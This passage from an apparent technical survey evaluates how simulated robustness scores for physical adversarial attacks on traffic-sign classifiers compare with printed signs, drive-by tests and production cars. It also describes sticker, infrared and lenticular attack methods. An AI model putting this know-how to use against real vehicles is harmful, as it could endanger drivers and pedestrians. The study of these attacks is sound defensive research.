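E[S_B(δ*)] ≥ max S(δ) ≥ E[S(δ*)]

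The left-hand inequality holds because δ* scores at least as well on the fixed set as the best pattern does, and the best pattern's average score there is its true rate. The right-hand inequality holds because no pattern has a higher true rate than the best one. Success on the attack's own transformations therefore overstates the true rate of δ* on average. Printing only the highest-scoring images causes the same bias, but the optimisation goes through thousands of candidate patterns.

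SPAS avoids this error as long as a program draws new transformations for scoring, because an overfitted pattern then gets a lower score. Overfitting could explain why SPAS rose by nearly 6 points between 32 and 512 copies in DARTS, while Morgulis and colleagues saw little difference between batch sizes. A larger fixed set covers more of the distribution, whereas fresh draws eventually cover it at any batch size. The comparison is only suggestive, because Morgulis and colleagues attacked only speed limit signs and used different brightness changes and a different penalty on size.

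### When the score itself is the objective

A black-box attack with access only to the classifier's labels has no probabilities or logits to optimise, so Feng and colleagues optimise transform-robustness instead. Their method first covers the starting sign with the target sign, then removes patches of the covering for as long as the score stays high enough. It then adjusts the colours of the remaining area by adding a small random change u, scaled by a factor β, and comparing the scores before and after.

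estimated direction = u · [score(δ + βu) − score(δ)] / β

The method moves the pattern towards u if the score rises and away from u if it falls. It averages ten trials for each step.

How well the approach works depends on the number of attack transformations. With 100, the score can change in steps of 1 percentage point, so it often reflects a slight improvement. If there is only one, the score is either 0 or 100 percent, and most small changes don't affect it. Feng and colleagues tried from 10 to 100 transformations, in steps of 10, on the 90 combinations, and rescored every finished attack with 100 to make the results comparable. With more transformations, transform-robustness rose and the altered area shrank, but the attacks needed more queries to the classifier.

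They also tested the attack with only one transformation, on all 1,806 combinations of starting sign and target class. To save further queries, they removed patches in random order instead of ranking them first.

| Version of the attack | Average transform-robustness | Altered pixels (of 1,024) | Queries per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 transformations, ranked patches | 77.8% | 170 | 126,000 |
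| 100 transformations, random order | 76.4% | 176 | 62,100 |
| One transformation, random order | 19.9% | 113 | 572 |

The random order made little difference, so the large drop came with the switch to a single transformation. Overfitting to one view probably explains only part of it, since this version also made less than a hundredth of the queries and altered a smaller area. Still, 1,665 of the attacks succeeded under at least one scoring transformation. An average success rate of 19.9 percent is poor for an altered sign that has to work throughout a car's approach, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attack might need the right conditions for only a moment to cause an accident.

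### Scoring with transformations the attack never used

Fresh draws from the same distribution can reveal that a pattern has overfitted to particular angles or brightness values, but not that the distribution omits relevant physical conditions, because the score omits them too. The blue sticker that failed outdoors had a transform-robustness of 80 percent, and no number of further draws with gamma correction would have exposed its weakness. Adding a constant to every channel in a second score would at least have varied the colour.

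Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested such mismatches directly. They attacked semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a picture, for example as "person" or "bicycle". They used the iterative least-likely-class attack that had done badly in Kurakin and colleagues' photographs, with a maximum change of 8 on a 0 to 255 scale.

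The experiment used four versions of the attack, one for each random transformation: JPEG compression, blur, colour jitter and conversion to greyscale. At every step, each version averaged the attack's direction over ten random draws. JPEG compression includes rounding, through which an attacker cannot calculate useful directions, so that part of the calculation treated the compressed image as identical to the original. Every version was then tested under every transformation.

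The table gives the network's accuracy after the attack, measured as intersection over union. For one class, this is the number of pixels that have that class in both the network's output and the correct labels, divided by the number that have it in at least one of them. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack built for | Tested with JPEG | Tested with blur | Tested with colour jitter | Tested with greyscale | Tested untransformed |
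|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 19.7 | 31.6 | 39.9 | 50.0 | 11.6 |
| Blur | 30.9 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 49.3 | 14.4 |
| Colour jitter | 17.2 | 21.3 | 15.7 | 32.0 | 12.0 |
| Greyscale | 17.4 | 22.4 | 16.3 | 13.6 | 24.4 |
| No transformation | 47.7 | 43.5 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 15.5 |

The four attacks tested by Arnab and colleagues were about equally strong under the transformations they were built for, with accuracies between 13.6 and 19.7, but differed much more under other transformations. The attack built for greyscale kept accuracy below 25 in every test, while the one built for JPEG compression let it rise to 50.0 when the images were converted to greyscale.

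An attack optimised for the wrong transformation can even do worse than one optimised for none. On greyscale images, the ordinary attack reduced accuracy to 25.2, about half the value left by the attacks built for JPEG compression and blur. This may be because compression and blur destroy fine detail and so favour broad patches of colour, which greyscale conversion removes. Arnab and colleagues leave open both the cause and whether an attack can withstand transformations that its maker did not model.

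They found the same problem with image size, which is closer to the resizing in SPAS. An attack calculated at full size cut the network's accuracy to 15.5 percent of its accuracy on clean images when the network processed the images at full size, but only to 96.9 percent at half size. When they calculated the attack at 50, 75 and 100 percent of full size together, this relative accuracy was between 16.8 and 20.4 percent at all three sizes. This shows that one attack can work at several known sizes, but they did not test it at sizes in between, such as 60 percent.

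These experiments measured lost accuracy rather than hits on a target class, and they included no traffic signs or changes of perspective, so their figures cannot be converted into SPAS. They do suggest a way to extend the score. Arnab and colleagues think that unmodelled transformations may explain why the stop signs made by Evtimov's group failed against the detectors that Lu and colleagues ran. A team that has optimised its images with added brightness could score them again with gamma correction, some blur or a wider range of angles. The score depends less on the attacker's choice of transformations if it holds up under these changes. A collapse would mean that the original SPAS mainly measured how well the images had been fitted to the transformations used in the test.

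## How the score compares with photographs and drive-by tests

Rescoring an image with different simulated transformations can expose a weakness. Checking whether a simulated score was right, however, requires making the object, photographing or filming it, and counting the successes again. A fair comparison uses the same image, classifier and definition of success in the simulated and physical tests. Few published tests meet all three conditions, and several compare results from a few hand-picked signs with an average over hundreds of others.

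### The drive-by test in DARTS

Sitawarin and colleagues printed six adversarial signs as 30-by-30-inch posters: two altered traffic signs, two logos and two custom signs. They chose images that the classifier had assigned to the target class consistently and with high confidence under the random transformations. They stuck each poster to a pole on the left side of the road, 2 metres above the ground. A GoPro camera behind the windscreen filmed at 30 frames per second while the car approached from about 25 metres at roughly 16 km/h. The recognition system searched every fifth frame for circles, then cropped and classified what it found.

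They calculated the result of each run as follows:

Drive-by success = (frames in which the system reads the sign as the target class) / (frames in which the system detects the sign)

At 16 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in 5.6 seconds. One run therefore has about 170 frames, and the system processes about 34 of them, one for every 74 centimetres of road. Each white-box rate is an average over two signs and three runs, so it is based on at most about 200 processed frames.

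The table shows the drive-by results next to the average SPAS of the sets the signs came from. For the second classifier, Sitawarin and colleagues reused the same videos and reported only the best-performing sign of each type.

| Attack set | Average SPAS, whole set | Drive-by success, two printed signs | Average SPAS, second classifier | Drive-by success, second classifier, best sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
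| Traffic signs | 36.65% | 92.82% | 6.08% | 96.68% |
| Logos | 65.07% | 52.50% | 12.57% | 32.73% |
| Custom signs | 18.72% | 96.51% | 6.00% | 97.71% |

The three sets ranked in the reverse order in the drive-by tests compared with the simulation. Logos had by far the highest average SPAS and the lowest drive-by success, while custom signs had the lowest average SPAS and the highest drive-by success. This reversal is only weak evidence that the score fails, because three sets would end up in exactly reversed order one time in six by chance, and the two columns describe different images.

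Each SPAS average covers between 140 and 440 attacks, most of which were never printed. The printed signs came from the top of each set, so their scores must have been far above the average, at least for traffic signs and custom signs. Sitawarin and colleagues do not list those individual scores. If all six were near 100 percent, the simulated scores were roughly accurate for two of the three sign types and too high for the logos. Each image was scored on only ten random draws, so some of the printed signs may have scored high partly by luck.

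Two signs per type are also too few to represent the type. A drive-by success of 52.50 percent could come from two logos that each worked about half the time, or from one that nearly always worked and one that almost never did. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the logo result was due to a difficult target class. They also note that the traffic-sign attack turned one speed limit into another, which may have made it easier. Both explanations are about the particular signs they printed rather than logos or traffic signs in general.

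SPAS also divides by all transformed copies, whereas drive-by success divides only by the frames in which the detector found the sign. If the system processes 34 frames, detects the sign in 20 and reads it as the target class in 19, the drive-by success is 95 percent, although the attack worked in only 56 percent of the processed frames.

A set with a low average SPAS can still contain signs that work well. The sets averaged about 6 percent against the second classifier, but one traffic sign and one custom sign from them fooled it in more than 96 percent of frames. The average is useful for comparing two attack methods, but it matters less to an attacker who needs only one working sign.

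### Three stickers with their own scores

Feng and colleagues published a simulated score for each printed attack, which the DARTS test lacks. They designed stickers to make a classifier label a 30-inch stop sign as a 30 km/h limit, a pedestrian sign or "turn left ahead". For each attack, they took 70 photographs outdoors, 70 indoors with the lights on and 70 indoors with the lights off. Each set had five photographs from each of 14 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 45°. A detector located the sign in each photograph, and the classifier labelled the cropped sign.

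They also filmed each sign from an approaching car on a private lot and analysed every tenth frame.

| Target class | Transform-robustness | Photographs, indoors, lights off | Photographs, indoors, lights on | Photographs, outdoors | Drive-by video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h limit | 86% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 100% | 97.5% of 40 frames |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 97.1% | 85.7% | 100% | 82.1% of 39 frames |
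| Turn left ahead | 80% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 0% | 19% of 42 frames |

The 30 km/h and pedestrian attacks did better in every physical test than in the simulation. The camera positions probably explain part of this. Half of the 14 positions were apparently straight in front of the sign, and only three were at more than 15°. The simulation drew angles evenly up to 50° either way, so 70 percent of its copies were turned by more than 15°. The clean stop sign also did better in photographs, keeping its label in at least 95.7 percent of them under each kind of light, compared with 92 percent of simulated copies.

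Feng and colleagues note that the pedestrian attack's 82.1 percent success rate on video is close to its simulated 79 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the video result would have a standard error of 6 points even if all 39 frames were independent, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Photographs taken from the same position are also nearly identical. With five photographs from each of 14 positions, a result of 85.7 percent (60 of 70) could mean that the attack failed completely from two positions and worked from the other twelve.

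These drive-by rates also differ from the DARTS measure in which frames they count. The detector could not find the sign in some frames, particularly distant ones, so Feng and colleagues cropped those frames by hand and kept them in the count. The DARTS formula would have excluded them from both the numerator and the denominator.

### Why the blue sticker failed

The "turn left ahead" sticker and the pedestrian sticker had simulated scores of 80 and 79 percent. With 100 random draws each, the standard error of a single score is about 4 points, so this difference is well within sampling error. But their success rates on video were 63 points apart, and in outdoor photographs they were at opposite ends of the scale.

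Feng and colleagues traced the failure to a blue patch over the letter P in "STOP". Many of its pixels were pure blue, with no red or green. Gamma correction leaves that color unchanged, so the attack could depend on an exact shade of blue without lowering its score.

The printed blue didn't match the intended colour. Feng and colleagues found blue harder to print than other colours, and outdoors the sun's glare changed it further. Glare adds white light to a surface, which raises the red and green values and makes the blue paler. No gamma exponent can reproduce that change, because a red or green value of 0 stays at 0.

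To test this explanation, they darkened the outdoor photographs on a computer and classified them again. Success rose from 0 to 52.9 percent, or 37 of 70 photographs. Raising the contrast and lowering the brightness of the drive-by frames increased success from 19 to 47.6 percent, and the attack now worked in all of the last 11 frames.

These results are good evidence that light caused much of the failure, but they also suggest that it was not the only cause. The darkened outdoor photographs scored 52.9 percent and the indoor ones 55.7 percent, so darkening removed nearly all of the difference between sunlight and room light. Both scores were still about 25 points below the simulated score. Printing error is a plausible reason for that gap, since the same misprinted blue was on the sign indoors. However, Feng and colleagues chose the adjustments after seeing the attack fail, and they do not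 report how the same adjustments affect photographs of the other two stickers.

They had also tried to prevent such errors by penalising colours that a printer cannot reproduce. This often left too few colours to find a good attack.

The 30 km/h and pedestrian stickers did best outdoors, succeeding in all 140 photographs, so sunlight alone did not make attacks fail. The loss depended on how the pattern used colour, and counting the pixels with channel values at 0 or 255 before printing could have revealed the risk.

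### Printed objects seen from all sides

Athalye and colleagues used a 3D printer to make a turtle with the target class "rifle" and a baseball with the target class "espresso". They walked around each object, moving the camera up and down, and took 100 photographs.

| Object | Target class | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

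Comparing these results with the average of 83.4 percent for simulated 3D objects does not show that the turtle result precisely confirms the simulated average or that the baseball was a failure. The simulated objects included turtles and baseballs, but the printed versions had different surface patterns, which Athalye and colleagues optimised over a wider range of transformations. They give no simulated score for either printed object.

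The spread of the simulated scores is more informative than their average. The standard deviation was 21.7 points, so a result of 59 percent is only 1.1 standard deviations below the mean. The results for both printed objects were typical of the simulated group. The gap between the two objects is too large to be due to chance variation in the photographs Athalye and colleagues took, because the standard errors are only about 4 and 5 points.

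The classifier labelled the clean turtle and the clean baseball correctly in every photograph, so the surface patterns caused the errors. Many of the misses were close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". If any wrong label counted as a success, the turtle's rate would be 98 percent and the baseball's 90 percent. A score that counts only exact hits on the target class therefore omits most of the physical effect the patterns still had when these attacks missed.

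Colour was again the main difficulty in manufacturing. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors, which varied from one print to the next, even in good commercial 3D prints, and they allowed for them when optimising the patterns. The blue sticker had no such allowance, which may be one reason a crude model of colour error worked better for the turtle than gamma correction did for the stop sign.

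### A television screen between the simulation and the road

Morgulis and colleagues wanted to fool the sign recognition system of a production car without access to its classifier. They expected fewer than 5 percent of their adversarial signs to transfer, so they would have had to print a very large number to find a few that worked. Because printing is the slow and expensive part of a physical test, they found a way to postpone it.

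The researchers displayed the signs on a television screen and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45° to either side and up to 15° vertically. They ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to make the attacks, then calculated each sign's physical adversarial success rate. This rate excludes views in which the classifier misreads the clean sign.

The procedure narrowed the signs down in stages:

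1. They computed about 1,500 adversarial speed limit signs with many different settings, covering every combination of starting sign and target class.
2. They tested all of them on the screen and kept those that scored above 0.9, which left about 100.
3. They inspected these by eye and chose a final group to print, with high scores and a range of visible strength.
4. They placed the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert, mixed with clean signs, and drove past them for several laps.

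The screen test is a middle step. Distance, viewing angle, lens and camera sensor are all real, so testers don't have to guess a range for a perspective setting or choose a formula for brightness. But a screen emits its own light instead of reflecting the sun, and it has no ink, so the test could not have revealed the glare and misprinted blue that defeated the sticker on the stop sign. The test also could not include the production car, because its sign recognition worked only while the car was moving.

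On the track, the car passed the signs at 30 to 70 km/h, in different lane positions and over several hours of changing daylight. Morgulis and colleagues read the car's decisions from its internal data network. The system reacted to an adversarial sign in one of four ways: it reported the original speed limit, reported the target class, showed nothing, or froze for about a minute. They counted the target class and the freeze as successes. They counted showing nothing as a failure, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence.

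About 40 percent of the printed signs fooled the car, although all of them had succeeded in more than 90 percent of the usable simulated views. The drop was large, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of signs and the second is a share of views. The signs that fooled the car did so on almost every lap, despite changes in speed and light. Since results varied much more between signs than between laps, the unfamiliar recognition system is a more likely cause of the failures than the viewing conditions. A simulation of angles and brightness cannot predict that kind of failure unless it also includes the car's own classifier.

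The 40 percent yield is far better than the 5 percent that Morgulis and colleagues had expected, but the 5 percent was a guess. They did not print any signs that had done badly in the screening, so the experiment cannot show how much of the success came from the screening and how much from the car being easier to fool than they had assumed.

The success rates on other commercial cars, which range from 6.67 to 97 percent, are little help in judging any simulated score because the cars, attacks and signs all differed. Wang and colleagues tried attacks from earlier papers, whereas Morgulis and colleagues had screened 1,500 candidates of their own.

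### Edge patches on paper

In December 2025, Ji and colleagues tested adversarial patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign, both as digital files and as prints. The attack's highest digital success rate against one classifier was 84.09 percent. They then printed attacked signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15° to either side. The same classifier misread 78.3 percent of them.

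Printing probably lowered the success rate by more than 6 points. The digital rate covers all 265 test images, including those on which the attack failed, whereas Ji and colleagues printed examples that had already succeeded and that transferred best to other classifiers. When they retested successful examples digitally on the classifier that had produced them, nearly all still worked. The fairer starting point is therefore close to 100 percent, which puts the loss at about 20 points.

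The test also seems to have been small. All four success rates in the photographs are multiples of 1/60, which suggests a total of 60 or a multiple of 60. With 60 independent photographs, a rate of 78.3 percent would have a standard error of 5.3 percentage points.

Three other classifiers misclassified between 43.3 and 51.7 percent of the photographs. As with the production car, changing the classifier reduced the attack's success more than moving from digital files to printed images did. Success also fell with distance but changed little with angle. The angle test was mild, since viewing a sign at 15° reduces its apparent width by only about 3 percent. All four classifiers labeled every clean photograph correctly, so ordinary recognition errors did not inflate the results. But any wrong label counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than a specific target label.

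### Patterns of infrared light

In September 2025, *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* compared simulation with reality for both the model of the light and the finished attack. The attacker prints small squares on a transparent film and places it in front of an infrared lamp, which projects the pattern onto a sign. People cannot see infrared light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it as a colour change, mostly in the red channel. The squares block some of the light, so the parts of the sign in their shadow keep their normal colours.

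The simulation imitates the lamp by adding a share of each pixel's red value to all three channels:

new value of channel c = old value of channel c + ρ_c · old red value

The factor ρ_c differs between red, green and blue and shrinks as the surrounding light gets stronger. The team estimated it from pairs of photographs of the same sign, with the lamp on and off, under surrounding light of 100 to 6,000 lux. The colour model is therefore based on measurements, unlike the brightness ranges in the earlier studies.

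To check the model, the researchers ran the attack on photographs of signs under the real lamp and on images with simulated infrared light. It succeeded on all the real infrared images, whatever the number of squares, and on 88 to 94 percent of the simulated ones. It also took far fewer attempts on the real images, with averages of 11 to 42 compared with 77 to 164. The researchers conclude that the simulation describes a worst case and attacks should do better in reality. The check supports this for the colour of the light, but because they searched for a separate pattern on each kind of image, it did not test whether one finished pattern scores the same on both.

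The team then projected ten patterns for each kind of attack onto real signs. "Brake" attacks are meant to make a speed limit look lower, "accelerate" attacks to make it look higher, and "ignore stop" attacks to make a stop sign look like a speed limit. The digital column gives the range of results for German signs between 2,000 and 10 lux of simulated light. The real tests took place in about 1,000 lux.

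| Attack | Digital | Indoors | Outdoors | Moving car, 10 km/h | Moving car, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 93–96% | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Accelerate | about 100% | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Ignore stop | 70–76% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |

In the digital tests, "accelerate" ranked first and "ignore stop" last. Outdoors, with a stationary camera, the order was reversed. The evidence for a real reversal is weak, because the outdoor rates of 80 and 100 percent mean eight and ten successes out of ten. If both attacks were equally good and two of the 20 patterns happened to fail, both failures would belong to the same attack 47 percent of the time. In the moving car, "ignore stop" ranked second at 10 km/h and last at 30 km/h, so the order was not consistent across the physical tests either.

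The high physical rates do not prove the simulation is too pessimistic. The team made the projected patterns separately, at a higher resolution and with larger squares, and optimised them over random changes of angle, distance, brightness and alignment. The digital attack stopped as soon as it found a pattern that worked on the unchanged view. The physical test also used only one pair of signs for each kind of attack, such as a limit of 100 read as 30, while the digital averages cover many pairs.

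The team suspects that reflections of the lamp on the sign weakened the "accelerate" attack from some positions. Their random transformations did not include such reflections. The blue sticker failed in a similar way, with a lighting effect missing from the simulation hurting one pattern more than the others.

### How well simulated scores rank attacks

The table brings the comparisons together. Its last column shows whether the simulated and physical figures describe the same attacks.

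| Test | Simulated or digital success | Physical success | Same attacks in both columns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and colleagues, traffic signs | 36.65% | 92.82% drive-by | No, two high scorers from the set |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, logos | 65.07% | 52.50% drive-by | No, two high scorers from the set |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, custom signs | 18.72% | 96.51% drive-by | No, two high scorers from the set |
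| Feng and colleagues, 30 km/h | 86% | 92.9–100% in photographs, 97.5% drive-by | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues, pedestrians | 79% | 85.7–100% in photographs, 82.1% drive-by | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues, turn left ahead | 80% | 0–55.7% in photographs, 19% drive-by | Yes |
| Athalye and colleagues, turtle | 83.4% (average of 200 objects) | 82% in photographs | No |
| Athalye and colleagues, baseball | 83.4% (average of 200 objects) | 59% in photographs | No |
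| Morgulis and colleagues | Above 90% of views on a screen | About 40% of signs fooled the car | Yes, but with a different classifier |
| Ji and colleagues | 84.09% | 78.3% in photographs | No, successful examples only |
| *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, brake | 93–96% | 90–100% | No, new patterns |
| *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, accelerate | About 100% | 80–100% | No, new patterns |
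| *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, ignore stop | 70–76% | 84.5–100% | No, new patterns |

The three stickers made by Feng and colleagues are the only attacks with both a simulated score and physical results on the same classifier. The sticker with the highest score also did best on video, but the other two scored only one point apart even though one of them failed on video. Three attacks with scores between 79 and 86 percent are not enough to show whether the score separates good attacks from bad ones.

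Comparisons between types of attack also give little support for the score. The three sets in DARTS ranked in the opposite order on the road, as did the infrared attacks outdoors, although both reversals could be due to chance or to the choice of signs. In the 2026 studies, Woo and Lee found that the printed pattern with the best digital results was the weaker one on real vehicles, while Shrestha and colleagues' physical test was too small to contradict their simulated prediction of 12.1 percent.

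There is better support for using the score as a filter. Printed high-scoring images have often worked, including two of the three stickers and, if the paired averages are a fair guide, four of the six DARTS signs. The evidence is incomplete because none of these teams printed low-scoring images. If most of those had also worked on the road, filtering by score would have made little difference.

A better test would print images from the whole range of scores and compare their ranking by score with their ranking by success in physical tests. The rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With six signs, as in DARTS, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. With 30 signs, about 0.36 would be enough.

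## What the score leaves out and what richer tests add

Printing signs with scores across the whole range would show how inaccurate SPAS is, but not why. Many of the likely causes are in the steps between a printed sign and a car's decision, most of which SPAS leaves out.

### From the printed sign to the car's decision

| Stage | On the road | In SPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Ink cannot reproduce every colour, and the printer and paper lose fine detail | The pixel values of the file |
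| Light | Glare and shadow change some parts of the sign more than others | One brightness change for the whole image |
| Scene | Leaves, dirt or snow can cover part of the sign, and the background varies | The whole sign on its original background |
| Lens and sensor | The lens blurs and distorts, the sensor adds noise, and the camera adjusts colours and compresses the image | Resizing only |
| Motion | The moving car smears the picture | Nothing |
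| Detection and cropping | A detector has to find the sign, and may crop it badly | A ready-cropped image |
| Confidence threshold | The system can discard uncertain answers | Every top-ranked label counts |
| Frames over time | The system combines many similar frames | Each copy counts separately |
| Driving decision | The car may check the sign against other sensors, and needs time to brake | Nothing |

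Printing alone can remove most of an attack's effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digitally inserted patches lowered object detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66. Printed versions lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital effect. On average, 99.34 percent of a patch's pixels differed between the digital and printed versions, though this figure doesn't measure how much each pixel changed. Pixel values also varied from moment to moment under controlled conditions, so the classifier receives varying images even from a motionless camera.

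The printer and paper matter too. Wang, Liu and colleagues note in their survey that a high-resolution printer preserves more of the pattern, and that smooth art paper takes ink better than rougher paper.

Because SPAS skips detection, it can make a failed attack look successful. The road system in DARTS finds signs by smoothing each frame, tracing the edges and searching for circles. Suppose an attacker's pattern breaks up the outline of a round sign, so that the system finds it in only one frame out of ten. The sign could still have a SPAS of 100 percent, because the classifier receives every copy already cropped, but the car would read the target class in only a tenth of the frames. SPAS also does not count a missed sign as a success, even if the attacker only wanted the sign to go undetected.

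Detection causes considerable error even without an attack. The main classifier in DARTS labelled 98.5 percent of already cropped signs correctly. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran the detector and classifier together on full road scenes, the mean average precision was 77.1 percent. This measure also penalises missed signs and false alarms, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Frames that fail together

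SPAS draws each transformation independently, so an image with a score of 80 percent succeeds in four views out of five, with the failures scattered at random. On the road, neighbouring frames have almost the same angle, distance and light, so an attack can work for most of the approach and then fail throughout the last stretch.

Suppose a car processes 20 frames as it approaches a sign and acts on the majority label in the last five. The results for three adversarial images are below. Each image's share of hits equals its SPAS, and the car's classifier outputs the correct label on every miss.

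| Image | Hits in the first 15 frames | Hits in the last 5 frames | SPAS | Car's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 80% | Target class |
| B | 15 | 1 | 80% | Correct label |
| C | 0 | 5 | 25% | Target class |

Images A and B have the same score but lead to opposite decisions. Image C scores less than a third as high as B, but it fools the car because it works at the right moment.

If frames were independent, an image with a success rate of 80 percent would win this vote 94 percent of the time and would fail in all of the last four frames in only one of 625 approaches. A simulation could avoid this assumption by sampling whole approaches instead of single views. For each approach, it would choose a speed, lane position and lighting, then calculate the view in each frame. It would then count how many approaches end with the target class.

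Real cars may not use a majority vote. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the four commercial models by placing a sign in view of each stationary car for one to three seconds, hiding it for up to a minute, and then driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still retained the detection, whereas ordinary object tracking drops one within about three seconds.

This memory has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. To hide a sign, an attack must work throughout the approach, because one successful detection is enough for the car to store the sign. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. Wang, Xie and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If f₁ to f_m are the attack's success rates in those stretches, then

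Success in hiding a sign = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

Success in showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_m)

If each attack has a 50 percent chance of success in each of five independent stretches, the hiding attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time because it must work in all five. The false sign succeeds about 97 percent of the time because it only has to work in one.

They applied the first formula to printed stop signs made with RP2, the method from Evtimov's group. The attack hid the sign from its target detector in nearly all frames taken from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 percent of those taken from between 5 and 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8 percent, but its score under the formula was 6.6 percent.

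The result depends heavily on how quickly a car memorises a sign, and the experiment showed only that one second is enough. At 30 miles per hour, a 30-metre approach contains about 2.2 stretches of one second or 45 of a twentieth of a second. An attack with a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign in each stretch would succeed in 79 percent of approaches if memorising takes one second, but in 0.9 percent if it takes a twentieth of a second. Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged over this range of times. Their formulas treat the stretches as independent, so they only partly solve the problem of frames that fail together.

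Two attacks in DARTS can have the same score but pose different levels of threat. A logo that passes for a traffic sign may only need to fool the car along one stretch of road. An altered traffic sign may also have to keep the car from storing the correct label.

### The average and the worst case

An average can also conceal a few views with a very different result. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured this gap on clean images, using only rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10 percent of the image size. They searched for the worst combination in three ways:

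- **Grid search** tries 31 rotations and five shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations, and counts the image as misclassified if any of them gives a wrong label.
- **Worst of ten** draws ten random combinations and keeps the one with the largest error.
- **Gradient search** starts at a random combination and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that increases the error.

The table gives the accuracy of standard classifiers. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

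| Images | Unchanged | Random change | Worst of ten | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, a random change lowered the classifier's accuracy by 13 percentage points, but the worst change lowered it by 45. Gradient search left accuracy at 63.1 percent, while ten random tries brought it much lower. Engstrom and colleagues explain that the search gets stuck because the error has many small peaks. The angles that fool a classifier are also scattered, so testing only 0°, 15° and 30° could miss a failure in between.

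The worst-of-ten results show that some pictures withstand nearly every random change and others very few. On ImageNet, 47.8 percent of pictures survived all ten changes. Only 1 percent would have survived if every picture had the same 63.4 percent chance of surviving each change.

Improving average accuracy may do little for the worst case. Training the ImageNet classifier on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised its accuracy to 68.6 percent under random changes, but only to 32.9 percent under a grid search for the worst change. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised these accuracies to 73.2 and 52.8 percent.

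A SPAS test already produces ten copies of each image, so a team can also report how many images scored ten hits and how many scored at least one, without running more tests. But ten random copies can easily miss rare views. If a type of view makes up 1 percent of the range, they have less than a 10 percent chance of including it.

| Number | Question for an attacker | Question for a defender |
|---|---|---|
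| SPAS | How often will a random view give the target class? | How common is this error across the simulated conditions? |
| Result in the attack's worst view | Can any view spoil the attack? | Does the car have at least one chance to avoid the error? |
| Result in the attack's best view | Can the attack work even briefly? | Is the classifier safe from every view? |
| Share of approaches that end with the target class | Will the car act on the false label? | How often would the whole system make the wrong decision? |

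If a car remembers the signs it has read, the attack's best view can matter more to a defender than the average. For an attacker who can print only one sign and needs it to work on most cars, the average is more useful, and the share of drives past the sign in which the attack succeeds is better still.

### Signs that change with the view

Some attacks produce a different label on purpose when the view changes. Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, add a single pattern to an image and assign a separate target class to each of several transformation settings. They minimise the sum of the classifier's errors over those pairs:

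minimise Σᵢ loss(f(T(x + δ; θᵢ)), yᵢ), keeping δ below a limit

Here δ is the pattern, θᵢ is a setting such as half size, and yᵢ is the label the attacker wants at that setting. Unlike EOT, which uses the same target label for all settings, this method specifies a label for each one. Tan and colleagues also vary each setting slightly during optimisation to make the attack less fragile.

One attack makes a classifier label the same image differently depending on its size. In a test on 1,000 digital images, with no pixel value changed by more than 8, each image had one target class near half size, another near full size and a third near one and a half times its size. ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, gave the target labels in 87.2, 98.7 and 99.6 percent of cases, respectively. The method also worked with blur, gamma correction and JPEG compression. An attacker can make one of the target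 labels the correct one, so that the image looks harmless until someone enlarges or brightens it.

If a test drew sizes evenly from those three ranges, a perfect attack of this kind would have a SPAS of 33 percent for each target class, the same as an ordinary attack that fails two times in three. A test limited to sizes near the original would miss two of the three labels. Recording each label with the setting that produced it would show that the label changes with size.

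Lenticular printing, the other attack in DARTS, is a limiting case because the object shows more than one picture. The attacker cuts two pictures into narrow strips, interlaces them, and puts the print behind a sheet of parallel lenses. Each strip is half as wide as a lens, and the lenses direct the two pictures to different viewing angles. A driver could see a harmless sign while the car's camera, mounted at a different height, captures a different one. The classifier correctly labels the picture the camera captures.

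SPAS cannot represent a sign that shows different pictures from different angles. Its perspective change moves the pixels of one flat image, which cannot turn "speed limit 60" into "no passing". The simulation would first have to choose the picture visible from each angle and then warp it.

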